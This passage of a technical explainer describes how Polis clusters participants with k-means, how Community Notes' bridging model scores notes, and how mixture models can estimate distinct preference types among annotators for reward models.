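where x is a participant's position and μ_g is the centre of group g. Finding the best possible division is computationally hard, and k-means offers only a shortcut. It can stop at a division that no single step improves even though a better one exists.

Polis runs the algorithm twice. The first run sorts participants into 100 small clusters, and the second sorts those clusters into two to five opinion groups. Small and colleagues explain that the first run mainly reduces the amount of data the software sends whenever it redraws the map. In a conversation with 5,000 participants, the second run handles 100 points instead of 5,000.

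Because k-means sees only the map, it cannot separate people who differ on a third dimension.

### Choosing the number of groups

The algorithm needs a value of k before it starts. Polis tries each value from two to five and compares the results by their *silhouette*, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other one. For each point,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

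where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A point at an average distance of 1 from its own group and 3 from the next has a silhouette of (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. A point equally far from both scores 0, and a negative score means that the point is closer to the other group. Polis chooses the k with the best overall score.

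The winning k can change from one update to the next, particularly early on, when a few votes can shift the whole map. To keep the display steady, Polis accepts a new k only after it has won four updates in a row. Suppose the display shows two groups, and k = 3 then wins three updates, loses one and wins the next four. Polis switches to three groups only at the eighth update.

Polis cannot conclude that all participants belong to one group. The range of candidates starts at two, and lowering it to one would not help, because b is the distance to another group, which doesn't exist when there is only one. The silhouette can therefore help choose between two groups and three, but it doesn't show whether people form separate groups at all. Even a high score can occur without separate groups. If people are spread evenly along a line with no gaps, cutting the line in half gives an average silhouette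 of about 0.63, close to the score of the point in the example above.

Gelauff gives the maximum number of groups as the smaller of 5 and 2 + ⌊n/12⌋, where n is the number of points to group and the brackets mean rounding down. Five groups are therefore possible only with at least 36 points. All the conversations he analysed were large enough to allow five groups. Small and colleagues say that the method as a whole needs at least dozens of participants and tens of statements.

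### Describing each group

A group on the map is only a set of dots until someone can say what its members think. For this, Polis calculates how *representative* each statement is of each group. It first estimates the probability that a member of group g casts vote v (agree or disagree) on statement c:

P_v(g, c) = (1 + N_v(g, c)) / (2 + N(g, c))

N is the number of group members who voted on the statement, and N_v is the number who cast vote v. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and keep it from being extreme when only a few people have voted. Representativeness is this probability divided by the same estimate for everyone outside the group.

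Suppose 30 of the 40 voters inside a group agree with a statement, as do 12 of the 60 voters outside it. The estimated probabilities of agreement are 31/42 = 0.74 and 13/62 = 0.21, so the representativeness is about 3.5, meaning that group members are roughly three and a half times as likely to agree as other participants. Small and colleagues call this ratio a "relative odds ratio", but the formula divides probabilities rather than odds. The odds ratio for the same estimates would be about 10.6.

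Polis then multiplies this number by a statistic that measures how unlikely the difference is to arise by chance. In the example, a standard test for comparing two proportions gives 5.5, so the product is about 19. If only four group members had voted on the statement and three had agreed, the percentage inside the group would be the same, but the product would fall to about 8. Multiplying by the statistic keeps statements with very few votes from dominating a group's description.

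For each group, Polis looks first for representative agreements and uses disagreements only if it finds none. Its descriptions therefore tend to present a group by what it supports, even when its members agree more about what they reject. In the Uber consultation, Polis chose statements about public safety, lax regulation and unfair competition with taxis to represent the anti-Uber group, and statements praising Uber's service and its drivers' safety to represent the other. These descriptions are coherent and match a dispute that people in Taiwan would have recognised.

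A high score is not independent evidence that a group exists, because Polis groups people who voted alike and then uses the same votes to show how they differ from everyone else. Almost any division of the map will produce some statements with high scores. Polis also uses the same estimates to score agreement across groups, so moving the boundary between groups can change which statements appear to have broad support.

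### How each update inherits from the last

When new votes arrive, Polis starts its update from the axes, the group centres and the count of consecutive wins from the previous update. This *warm start* saves a great deal of computation, because a few new votes usually change the map only slightly.

The shortcut should rarely affect the axes. Polis finds them by power iteration, which repeatedly adjusts a trial direction towards the direction of greatest spread. Given enough repetitions, almost any starting direction leads to the same axis.

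K-means is more sensitive to its starting point. Suppose four equally large clumps of participants sit at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units tall, and the algorithm has to divide them into two groups. If the starting centres are on the left and right, it pairs the clumps on each side, and every participant is 1 unit from their group's centre. If the starting centres are at the top and bottom, it pairs the two upper clumps and the two lower ones. Everyone is then 2 units from their group's centre, so the total squared distance is four times as large. The algorithm still stops there, because every clump is closer to its own group's centre than to the other. An update that starts from the top and bottom centres will therefore keep them, whereas a fresh start might find the better division.

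Two conversations that end with identical votes could therefore report different groups because the votes arrived in a different order.

### Reported and recomputed groups

Gelauff tested how much this history matters. He regrouped the participants using each conversation's final votes, without the warm start, and kept Polis's other settings and range of candidates. He had the number of groups Polis reported for 114 conversations and could recompute it for 112.

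| Number of groups | Conversations, as reported by Polis | Conversations, as recomputed by Gelauff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two counts matched in 70 of the 112 conversations. The recomputed count was higher in 33 and lower in 9. So in more than a third of the conversations, the same votes produced a different number of groups when their history no longer affected the result. Recomputing raised the number of conversations with four or five groups from 9 to 27.

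Gelauff cautions that the recomputed numbers of groups are no more correct than the reported ones. Both come from the same map, algorithm and range of two to five, and determining which number suits a particular conversation would require studying that conversation more closely. The comparison also does not separate the effect of inherited centres from that of the four-in-a-row rule, but it does show that the number of groups depends partly on how the software arrived at it. This matters because, as Gelauff points out, facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely lead with that number as a finding about the public.

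Even if a reconstruction finds the same number of groups as Polis, the groups may have different members. Gelauff tried to recover which group Polis had put each participant in, but could not do so "in any meaningful way". The exports contain only the final state and not the times of the updates, so nobody can replay the updates. He also found several bugs in the code, which may explain part of the failure.

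The published groups are hard to reproduce because they came out of a long series of calculations that Polis did not save, not because of chance. When Gelauff repeated the grouping from six random starting points in each of 180 conversations, the results were identical in 97.8% of cases. This fits with Polis Community's description, in which Polis starts k-means from the first distinct points in the data rather than from random ones. A fresh calculation is therefore highly repeatable.

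### Why Polis uses k-means

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes k-means as very old, simple and "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find" compared with newer techniques, but also as relatively predictable and easy to interpret. The developers are testing alternatives for analysis after a conversation, but say they are unlikely to put one into the "core real-time engine" without weighing the trade-offs carefully. That engine recalculates as people vote, so speed matters, and k-means is fast. Google's *What is k-means clustering?* explains that the method's workload grows only in proportion to the number of points times the number of groups, whereas many other methods slow down sharply on large datasets.

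The results are easy to read because each group has a centre, which represents its typical member, and everyone belongs to the group whose centre is nearest. But according to a course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, k-means assumes round clusters of similar size. The page shows a case in which a large cluster absorbs a small, dense one.

Grossi objects that a method of this kind can leave some individuals in a group whose centre is far from them. Suppose 600 people are spread evenly along an axis from 0 to 12, another 200 are at 20, and a minority of 20 is at 24. If k-means has to form three groups, it can give the minority its own group, or it can split the 600 in half and leave the minority with the 200. Separating the minority reduces the total squared distance to the group centres by about 290. Splitting the 600 reduces it by 5,400, although there is no gap where the split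 falls. K-means therefore splits the 600 and puts the minority in a group whose centre, at 20.4, is close to the 200 but 3.6 units from the minority.

This outcome follows from the formula, which adds up squared distances over everyone, so small gains for many people can outweigh larger gains for a few. That may be acceptable in a summary of where most participants stand, but it is harder to defend on a platform that people use partly to make minorities visible. Grossi points to "fair clustering" methods that try to protect individuals and small groups from such outcomes.

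The developers' claim of predictability is true of k-means itself, which gives the same answer whenever it starts from the same points and centres. The claim is weaker for Polis as a whole, because Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups. The case for speed applies only while people are voting. After a conversation closes, a convener has time to run slower methods on all the votes, and Gelauff recommends that conveners do their own analysis then instead of relying on the last groups Polis displayed.

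## Placing raters on an axis: how Community Notes does it

Polis groups participants so that a convener can describe their opinions, whereas Community Notes uses responses to decide whether X shows a note under a post. Contributors, who are ordinary users, write the notes and rate each other's as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings", and X shows it to everyone only if a program changes that status to "helpful". *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings each and found that X had published 10.85% of them.

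Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first it published a note if at least 84% of the note's ratings were "helpful". But *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject notes by opponents. If most of a note's raters were on the same side, the note could reach 84% with that side's support alone. Keith Coleman, one of the system's designers, says in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that on polarising topics such as COVID, the team wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful.

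On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced the percentage rule with a model that uses past ratings to estimate which raters usually disagree with each other. This approach is an example of *bridging*, which means rewarding items approved by people who usually disagree.

### The model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model that they and others at Twitter had built. It codes "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and later versions code "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The predicted rating of note n by rater u is

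r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The global mean μ is roughly the average of all ratings. The rater intercept i_u is positive for people who are generous with "helpful" ratings and negative for people who are strict. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a latent axis. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. If either is at zero, viewpoint does not affect the prediction.

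The *note intercept* i_n is the note's estimated helpfulness after the model removes agreement due to shared viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note becomes "helpful" if its intercept is at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

Suppose μ is 0.5 and a lenient rater, with an intercept of 0.1, is at +0.8 on the axis. A note with an intercept of 0.05 is on the other side, at −0.5. The predicted rating is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 + (0.8 × −0.5) = 0.25, so the model predicts that this person will reject the note even though the rater is lenient.

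Online shops and streaming services use the same formula to recommend goods and films. They use the product of the two factors to predict what a particular user will like. Community Notes estimates that product so that it can exclude it from each note's score, which is the same for everybody.

### Fitting the model

The program knows only the ratings, so it has to estimate the positions of raters and notes together. It looks for the values that minimise

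Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i · (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + λ_f · (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

The first sum covers only the ratings that people gave, whereas Polis fills each blank with an average. The program starts from provisional values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the total. The more differently two raters judged the same notes, the farther apart they generally end up. Which end of the axis is positive is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every factor leaves the predictions unchanged.

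The other terms are penalties for values far from zero, which keep a handful of ratings from producing extreme estimates. Andreou and Sirivianos, who refitted the model to match X's published code, add up the errors over all ratings but apply the penalty only once for each rater and each note, so it matters less as ratings accumulate.

Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, which penalizes an intercept five times as heavily as a factor of the same size. Suppose nine raters at +1 call a note helpful and nobody else rates it. With μ at 0.5 and rater intercepts at 0, the model fits these ratings when i_n + f_n is about 0.5. It could attribute the approval to the note's quality (i_n) or to the raters' viewpoint (f_n) and fit the ratings equally well. Equal penalties would give an intercept and a factor of about 0.25 each. The actual penalties give an intercept of 0.08 and a factor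 of 0.42, so the model attributes most of the approval to viewpoint.

Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they considered showing a poor note riskier for users and for the company's reputation than failing to show a good one. They used a single axis because a second barely improved predictions on their small dataset, but Andreou and Sirivianos argue that one axis is no longer enough.

### A worked example

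Now suppose there is also a tenth rater, at −1, who calls the note "not helpful". To keep the arithmetic short, μ stays at 0.5, the rater intercepts at 0 and the rater factors at +1 and −1, so only the note's intercept i and factor f are unknown. The program minimises

9 · (0.5 − i − f)² + (−0.5 − i + f)² + 0.15 · i² + 0.03 · f²

The minimum is where the slope is zero in both i and f, which gives two equations:

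10.15 · i + 8 · f = 4

8 · i + 10.03 · f = 5

The solution is i = 0.003 and f = 0.50. These values predict ratings of 1.00 from the nine raters and 0.01 from the tenth, which match all ten ratings almost exactly even though i, the note's general helpfulness, is close to zero. The average rating of 0.9 would have been enough under the old 84% rule, but the intercept is far below 0.40.

If the tenth rater also rates the note helpful, the numbers on the right-hand side become 5 and 4. The intercept rises to 0.48 and the factor falls to 0.02, so the note passes. The table shows three other rating patterns under the same assumptions.

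| Ratings | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at +1 say helpful, one at −1 says not helpful | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.50 | No |
| Five at +1 say helpful, five at −1 say not helpful | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| Nine at +1 say helpful, nobody else rates | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |
| Nine at +1 and one at −1 say helpful | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Ten at 0 say helpful | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0 | Yes |

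The first two notes get nearly the same score, although one has 90% approval and the other 50%. In both cases, everyone at +1 approves and everyone at −1 rejects, and the score does not reflect how many raters are on each side. This protects the smaller side from being outvoted. It also makes the result sensitive to a few people, since one rating from someone at −1 raises the score of the note in the third row from 0.08 to 0.48.

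In the last row, approval from ten people at zero is enough, although they have no record of disagreeing with each other. The formula requires that viewpoint cannot explain the approval, so the usual description of the rule, agreement among people who usually disagree, is not quite accurate. The difference matters because new raters also start near zero, whatever their politics. In practice, the fit would adjust the raters' positions as well as the note's, and X now applies further checks before publishing a note.

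### Positions and sides

The model's formula uses each rater's position on the axis, not just its sign, so it treats a rater at +0.05 much more like one at −0.05 than one at +0.9. Researchers often call everyone above zero one side and everyone below it the other, but the model itself doesn't assign raters to camps.

Whether the raters form two camps depends on how they are spread along the line. Andreou and Sirivianos found a single peak near the centre among all 1.07 million raters in their data. Two peaks appeared only among people with at least 50 ratings. Active raters may be more partisan, but the penalty also pulls people with few ratings towards zero, which would hide any division among them.

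The axis is whichever line best accounts for the ratings, so it has no built-in political meaning. Bertani and colleagues warn against reading positions on it as direct measures of ideology. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the axis in their data as left against right, with some support from comparisons with outside measures, but the topics don't divide in a simple way. Notes about guns and about Israel and Gaza fall on average on the opposite side of zero from notes about COVID, climate and immigration.

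### What the deployed system adds

Wojcik and colleagues first fit the model to notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, and give each note a provisional status. They then drop unreliable raters and fit the model again. To stay in, a rater must have agreed with the provisional status on at least 66% of the ratings that count for this test. Raters who have written notes also need at least five "helpful" notes for every "not helpful" one, and an average note intercept of at least 0.05. In the 2022 data, these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

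According to Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, in a September 2024 copy of X's documentation, the test generally counts only ratings made before a note first moved out of "needs more ratings". Otherwise, contributors could pass the test by copying a status that X had already announced.

The filter gives contributors a reason to guess what others will say instead of giving their own view, since they can lose influence by honestly dissenting from an eventual consensus. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research arguing that such rules push minority raters towards the majority. The filter also either excludes raters entirely or leaves them with full influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* points out that the model gives all remaining raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and proposes estimating each rater's quality as well.

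According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the current system also requires a note to have a factor between −0.5 and +0.5 and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. The factor limit can block a note that most people like but one side likes much more. The divisive note in the worked example has a factor of 0.496 and would just pass, so only its low intercept keeps it from appearing.

X now fits several versions of the model to different parts of the data. The Community Notes documentation describes a Core model for areas where the system is well established, such as the United States, and calls areas where it recently launched Expansion areas. Andreou and Sirivianos also list topic models, models for particular groups of contributors, and a newer method of combining ratings. Each has its own single axis, so the same person can have one position in the Core model and another in a topic model. This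 makes sense if people who disagree about elections agree about a war. The groups in the group models determine which ratings go into a fit, and are not the sides that the rule tries to bridge.

These details change often. X announced a new way of combining ratings in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in comments published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. The thresholds from 2022 therefore describe the core of the method, but not every rule that can decide a note's status today.

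### Meta's version

Meta introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025. Meta (2025) told the Oversight Board that it had initially built the system on X's open-source algorithm. It described a "Helpful Consensus" score that combines two measures. Helpfulness is the number of "helpful" ratings from contributors with enough rating history, and consensus reflects whether those contributors disagreed about earlier notes.

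The company illustrated this with three contributors. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as unhelpful. The notes stay unpublished because Alex and Harshita have not disagreed with each other in the past. A sixth note that all three rate as helpful has a better chance of being published.

Meta's *Community Notes*, a help page updated in September 2026, confirms that the system relies only on rating histories and that a contributor's ratings start to count after they have rated ten notes. Contributors can rate a note only as "helpful" or "not helpful". Meta publishes notes only in the United States so far, but has begun testing in 16 Latin American countries.

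Meta's approach is the same in principle as X's, but its public descriptions give neither the formula nor the threshold, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether it still uses the same equation. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, a 2026 advisory opinion, says that Meta planned to release data comparable to X's but had not made it available to the Board.

### From Birdwatch to a general idea

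Wojcik and colleagues say that, while they were developing their algorithm, the term "bridging-based ranking" appeared in a white paper that used Birdwatch as an example. In 2023, Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended the idea to recommender systems and governance more generally. Any bridging system needs an estimate of who is divided from whom and a rule that rewards approval from across the division.

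Bridging can also use categories that people declare, rather than positions estimated from their responses. Wojcik and colleagues mention an earlier project that identified Twitter users who called themselves Democrats or Republicans, and ranked accounts by whether members of both parties liked their tweets. Polis infers opinion groups and favours statements that all of them support. Community Notes bridges along a continuous line, which Wojcik and colleagues present as an advantage because it avoids the extra assumptions that clustering requires.

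The difference matters most for people in the middle. Polis puts someone near the boundary wholly in one group, so a small shift in the map can move that person's vote to the other group's total. On an axis, the same shift changes the person's position and the note's score only slightly. Community Notes still has a sharp cutoff, but it applies to the notes, which must pass a threshold.

### The case for inferring the axis

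Contributors never have to state their politics, which protects their privacy and makes cheating harder. If X asked for party membership, a group of partisans could register as members of the opposing party and fake agreement between the two sides. Under the current system, they would have to build up a history of rating like their opponents. The method also needs no list of parties or ideologies for each country.

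X publishes the algorithm's code and documentation, along with the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check the results. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model and compared notes X had published with notes it had rejected, the published note had the higher intercept in 99.3% of comparisons. Gelauff could not recover Polis's published groups in this way. But X keeps only the latest version of its data online, so the ratings behind Andreou and Sirivianos's main analysis are no longer available, and the later release is much smaller.

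Twitter also tested whether the chosen notes appealed to both parties. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed users who were not contributors, first in an August 2021 pilot and then in two main surveys in December 2021 and April 2022. In the December survey, Democrats found notes selected by the new model about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes selected by simpler rules, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. People who saw notes selected by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim than people who saw the tweet alone. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule.

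The December comparison probably overstates the model's advantage. Wojcik and colleagues used that survey, which covered only 38 notes, to choose among several algorithms, and the algorithm that does best in such a comparison tends to lead partly by luck. In the April survey, which used 46 new notes, the reduction was 26%. That survey included only notes that the model scored highly, so it did not compare the model with the old rule again.

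Bertani and colleagues later asked ten independent evaluators to judge 160 notes, half from before the change and half from after. The later notes scored an average of 28.8 and the earlier ones 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Agreement and accuracy

The model has no information about whether a note is true, so an accurate note that one side rejects gets a low intercept however good its sources are. Requiring approval from both sides filters out errors that correlate with raters' positions on the axis, but a note that repeats a false belief shared by both sides can still pass.

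A minority is especially easy to outvote when it doesn't fit the axis. Suppose a country's ethnic majority is divided between two parties, and the axis reflects that division. Ten supporters of each party, at +1 and −1, approve a note that spreads a falsehood about an ethnic minority. Two members of the minority, who are at zero because they belong to neither party, reject it. Under the same assumptions as before, the intercept is 9/22.15, or 0.41, so the note passes. The Oversight Board warns of this outcome and advises Meta to be extremely cautious in countries where a single axis cannot represent the divisions that drive political violence.

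The opposite failure, in which accurate notes never appear, is probably more common. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the design under-moderates polarising content and so creates risks for elections. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud, but only 7.4% on elections and 6.7% on immigration. Some of this gap may be justified, because notes on political topics may contain more opinion and fewer checkable facts. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that fewer than half of about 27,000 notes concerned hard news, so what contributors choose to write about also limits coverage.

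Defenders reply that cross-party agreement is a reasonable guide to accuracy, though not the same thing. Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople predicted fact-checkers' majority verdicts on headlines. But Community Notes contributors choose what to rate, and no one ensures that a note's raters are politically balanced.

Another defence is that a correction has to persuade the people who were misled. Wojcik and colleagues point out that readers may dismiss a well-sourced note because it sounds combative, in which case the other side's rejection is useful evidence about its wording. Their survey supports the claim that selected notes persuade people, with no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans. They call notes that pass this test "objectively informative". However, they measured whether readers became less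 likely to agree with the tweet, and a convincing but false note could have the same effect.

Supporters can also say that withholding a note does not declare it false, since most unpublished notes remain under "needs more ratings". Bertani and colleagues describe the design as trading coverage for broader agreement. On this view, a platform can accept the gaps if something else covers them. Most people the Oversight Board consulted wanted notes to complement professional fact-checkers. This defence is weaker for Meta, which ended its US fact-checking programme when it introduced Community Notes there.

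## Estimating preference types among annotators with mixture models

Community Notes estimates raters' viewpoints so that it can remove the effect of those viewpoints from a note's score. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually don't estimate viewpoints, and instead pool all their annotators' choices and fit one score to each answer. With a mixture model, they can estimate several sets of preferences from the same choices.

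### From choices to scores

Liu and colleagues divide the usual training process into stages. The developer first trains the language model to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

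The reward model predicts choices with the formula introduced at the start, σ(r(A) − r(B)). This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, it predicts that 88% of annotators will choose A. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising this sum over all comparisons:

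Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

### What a single score does to disagreement

Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement among annotators only by narrowing the gap between two answers' scores. For a single pair of answers, the narrower gap still reproduces the share of annotators who prefer each one, but with three answers, the scores may not reproduce the shares for every pair.

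Suppose half of the annotators score answers A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent between them. Annotators then choose A over B 69% of the time, and B over C just as often. To match both results, a single Bradley-Terry model must score A 0.80 above B and B 0.80 above C. This puts A 1.60 above C, which predicts that 83% of annotators will choose A over C, but only 74% do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves more generally that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several.

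With plentiful data, a single reward function ranks answers by how often a random annotator would prefer each one to a random alternative. In one of their examples, a third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. With the numbers they chose, medium-length summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative and rank first, although long and short summaries both have a higher average reward. Despite the tiny margin, training a model to maximise the score will push it towards a length that nobody strongly prefers.

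The ranking also depends on which options the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew survey questions. In 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking, and in 136 it could alter the top option. Collecting more data would not fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

### Several reward functions

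In a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each of the k types has its own reward function, r_c. If π_c is the share of type c, then

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_c π_c · σ(r_c(A) − r_c(B))

This formula does not specify what the type belongs to. In one version, it belongs to the annotator, who keeps it for every comparison. Let x_ij be the choice that annotator i made in comparison j, and p_c(x_ij) the probability that someone of type c would make it. The probability of all the recorded choices is then

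Π_i Σ_c π_c Π_j p_c(x_ij)

In the other version, each comparison has its own type:

Π_i Π_j Σ_c π_c p_c(x_ij)

The two formulas differ only in whether the sum over types is outside or inside the product over a person's choices, but this changes what a component can mean. In the first, a person's earlier choices are evidence about their later ones, whereas the second would give the same result if every choice came from a different person.

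A component in the second version may therefore represent a set of comparisons rather than a set of people. Suppose everyone likes short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for stories. If the reward functions are too simple to take the prompt into account, the model will fit one component that favours short answers and one that favours long ones, even though all the annotators agree.

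### Expectation-maximisation

The analyst starts without knowing the annotators' types or the reward functions, but knowing either would make the other easy to estimate. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM), which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described in general form in 1977, starts from a guess and alternates between working out each annotator's probable type and fitting a reward function to each type's choices.

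The expectation step calculates the probability that annotator i belongs to type c, given the current reward functions:

π_ic = π_c Π_j p_c(x_ij) / Σ_d π_d Π_j p_d(x_ij)

For example, suppose there are two equally common types, and every comparison is between a cautious answer and a direct one. Type 1 chooses the cautious answer with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.3. Ana makes five choices, four cautious and one direct. The probability of those choices is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 for type 1 and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0057 for type 2. Since the types are equally common, the probability that Ana belongs to type 1 is 0.0819/(0.0819 + 0.0057), or about 0.94. If she had made only one choice, a cautious one, the probability would have been about 0.73.

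The maximisation step refits the reward functions and the shares, counting each annotator towards each type in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose the only other annotator is Ben, who made one cautious choice and four direct ones. His probability of belonging to type 1 is about 0.02. Type 1's new rate of cautious choices is a weighted average of Ana's 0.80 and Ben's 0.20. Ana has nearly all the weight, so the rate moves from 0.80 to 0.79. Type 2's rate falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The algorithm then recalculates both annotators' probabilities from the new rates and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

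The procedure resembles k-means, except that each annotator can belong partly to several groups. As with k-means, the result depends on the starting point. If both types start with identical reward functions, every annotator belongs half to each and the types never separate. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) avoids this by starting with two copies of the same model and adding a little random noise. For reward models built on language models, the maximisation step has no exact solution, so researchers improve the fit gradually.

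### What repeated answers can show

Suppose half of a population chooses A over B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. If each person answers once, half of the answers will be A. A population of indifferent people who choose at random would give the same result, so collecting one answer each from more people cannot distinguish the two populations.

A second answer from each person makes it possible to tell the populations apart. Someone who chooses A with probability 0.9 gives two matching answers with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and so does someone who chooses A with probability 0.1. An indifferent person's two answers match only half the time. The table adds two other populations and assumes that each person makes several equivalent comparisons.

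| Population | One answer: chooses A | Two answers: both the same | Four answers: two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Half choose A with probability 0.9, half with 0.1 | 50% | 82% | 5% |
| Half choose A with probability 0.79, half with 0.21 | 50% | 67% | 17% |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 20% |

The population in the last row has no types, only a smooth range of leanings. Two or three answers per person cannot distinguish it from the two-type population in the row above. With four answers, the two differ by 3 percentage points. Repeated answers therefore show fairly easily that people differ in a lasting way, but showing that they fall into types takes many more answers. Determining whether there is more than one group requires separate tests.

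Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a general version of this result. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between annotators' average answers. They then prove that

(disagreement between two annotators) − (disagreement between two answers by one annotator) = τ/2

In the population with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average answers are +0.8 and −0.8, so τ is 0.64. Two different people disagree 50% of the time, and one person's two answers disagree 18% of the time. The difference of 32 percentage points is half of τ.

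A 50-50 result can also arise when most annotators would rather not choose, perhaps because both answers are bad, but the interface forces them to. An option to abstain can reveal this. Repeated answers can't, because an annotator who picks at random when forced to choose looks like one with weak preferences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the developer needs both repeated answers and the option to abstain to tell how much disagreement is lasting and how much comes from forced choices.

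In a test on simulated data, programs had to decide for each question whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the answer, or ask for more information. Only the program with both additional kinds of data reliably made the right decision, using 512 ordinary answers per question and at most 64 of each additional kind. The mathematical guarantee would require much more data, about 9,000 pairs of repeated answers for a single question in that simulation to be right 95% of the time. A developer would probably have to combine information across many questions.

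The proof also assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent once their type is known. This is doubtful if the same question appears twice, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a passing mood look like a lasting preference.

### Datasets without annotator identifiers

Without annotator identifiers, nobody can calculate how often one person's answers match. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without any information about annotators, nobody can learn which answers have the highest average reward across types.

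The reason is that the same choices can come from populations with opposite averages. If everyone slightly prefers A, by 0.41, then 60% of choices will be A. The same percentage results if 68% of people prefer A by 2 points and 32% prefer B by 6 points. In that population, the average reward is higher for B, by 0.56. (This assumes that one person's 6 points are comparable with another's 2, which is itself debatable.)

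Shirali and colleagues show that linking each choice in a dataset to just one other choice by the same person is enough to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and so to correct approximately for this variation. A stable pseudonym for each annotator would provide these links.

They also tested the other extreme, in which every type labels every comparison. They gave simulated annotators different preferences about length and trained a reward model using only comparisons on which all the types agreed. This model matched the true average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for a standard reward model trained on anonymous choices.

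Researchers can still fit a mixture to anonymous data, sometimes successfully. In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* recovered the separate preferences of two annotators without using identifiers. This is possible because pooled choices from a mixture can show patterns that a single Bradley-Terry model can't fit. In the example with answers A, B and C, a single model predicted 83% where the true figure was 74%, and a model with two types could remove the discrepancy.

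But the toy experiment succeeded because the researchers knew exactly how their simulated annotators made choices. Real people may depart from the Bradley-Terry formula for reasons other than belonging to different preference types, such as being less consistent when answers are long. A second component can fit that departure too, so the model's fit will improve even though there is only one type of person.

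Models that estimate a spread of rewards instead of separate types face a similar problem. Fang and colleagues consider a model that gives each answer an average reward and a variance. Doubling all the averages and standard deviations leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the variances. They prove that two extra labels per answer solve the problem, each indicating whether the answer's quality exceeds a threshold. But in their experiments, these labels came from other reward models and from language models used as judges, so the variances partly reflect how those models rate answers.

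Another option is to ask each person to compare more than two answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who also found that choices between two answers can be insufficient when subpopulations differ systematically, and who argue for comparisons among three. A ranking of three answers provides several choices known to come from the same person, even if the dataset doesn't identify that person anywhere else.

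### MaxMin-RLHF and small groups

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which fits one reward model per group of annotators and then trains the language model for whichever group is worst off. An analyst can supply the groups or let a clustering algorithm find them.

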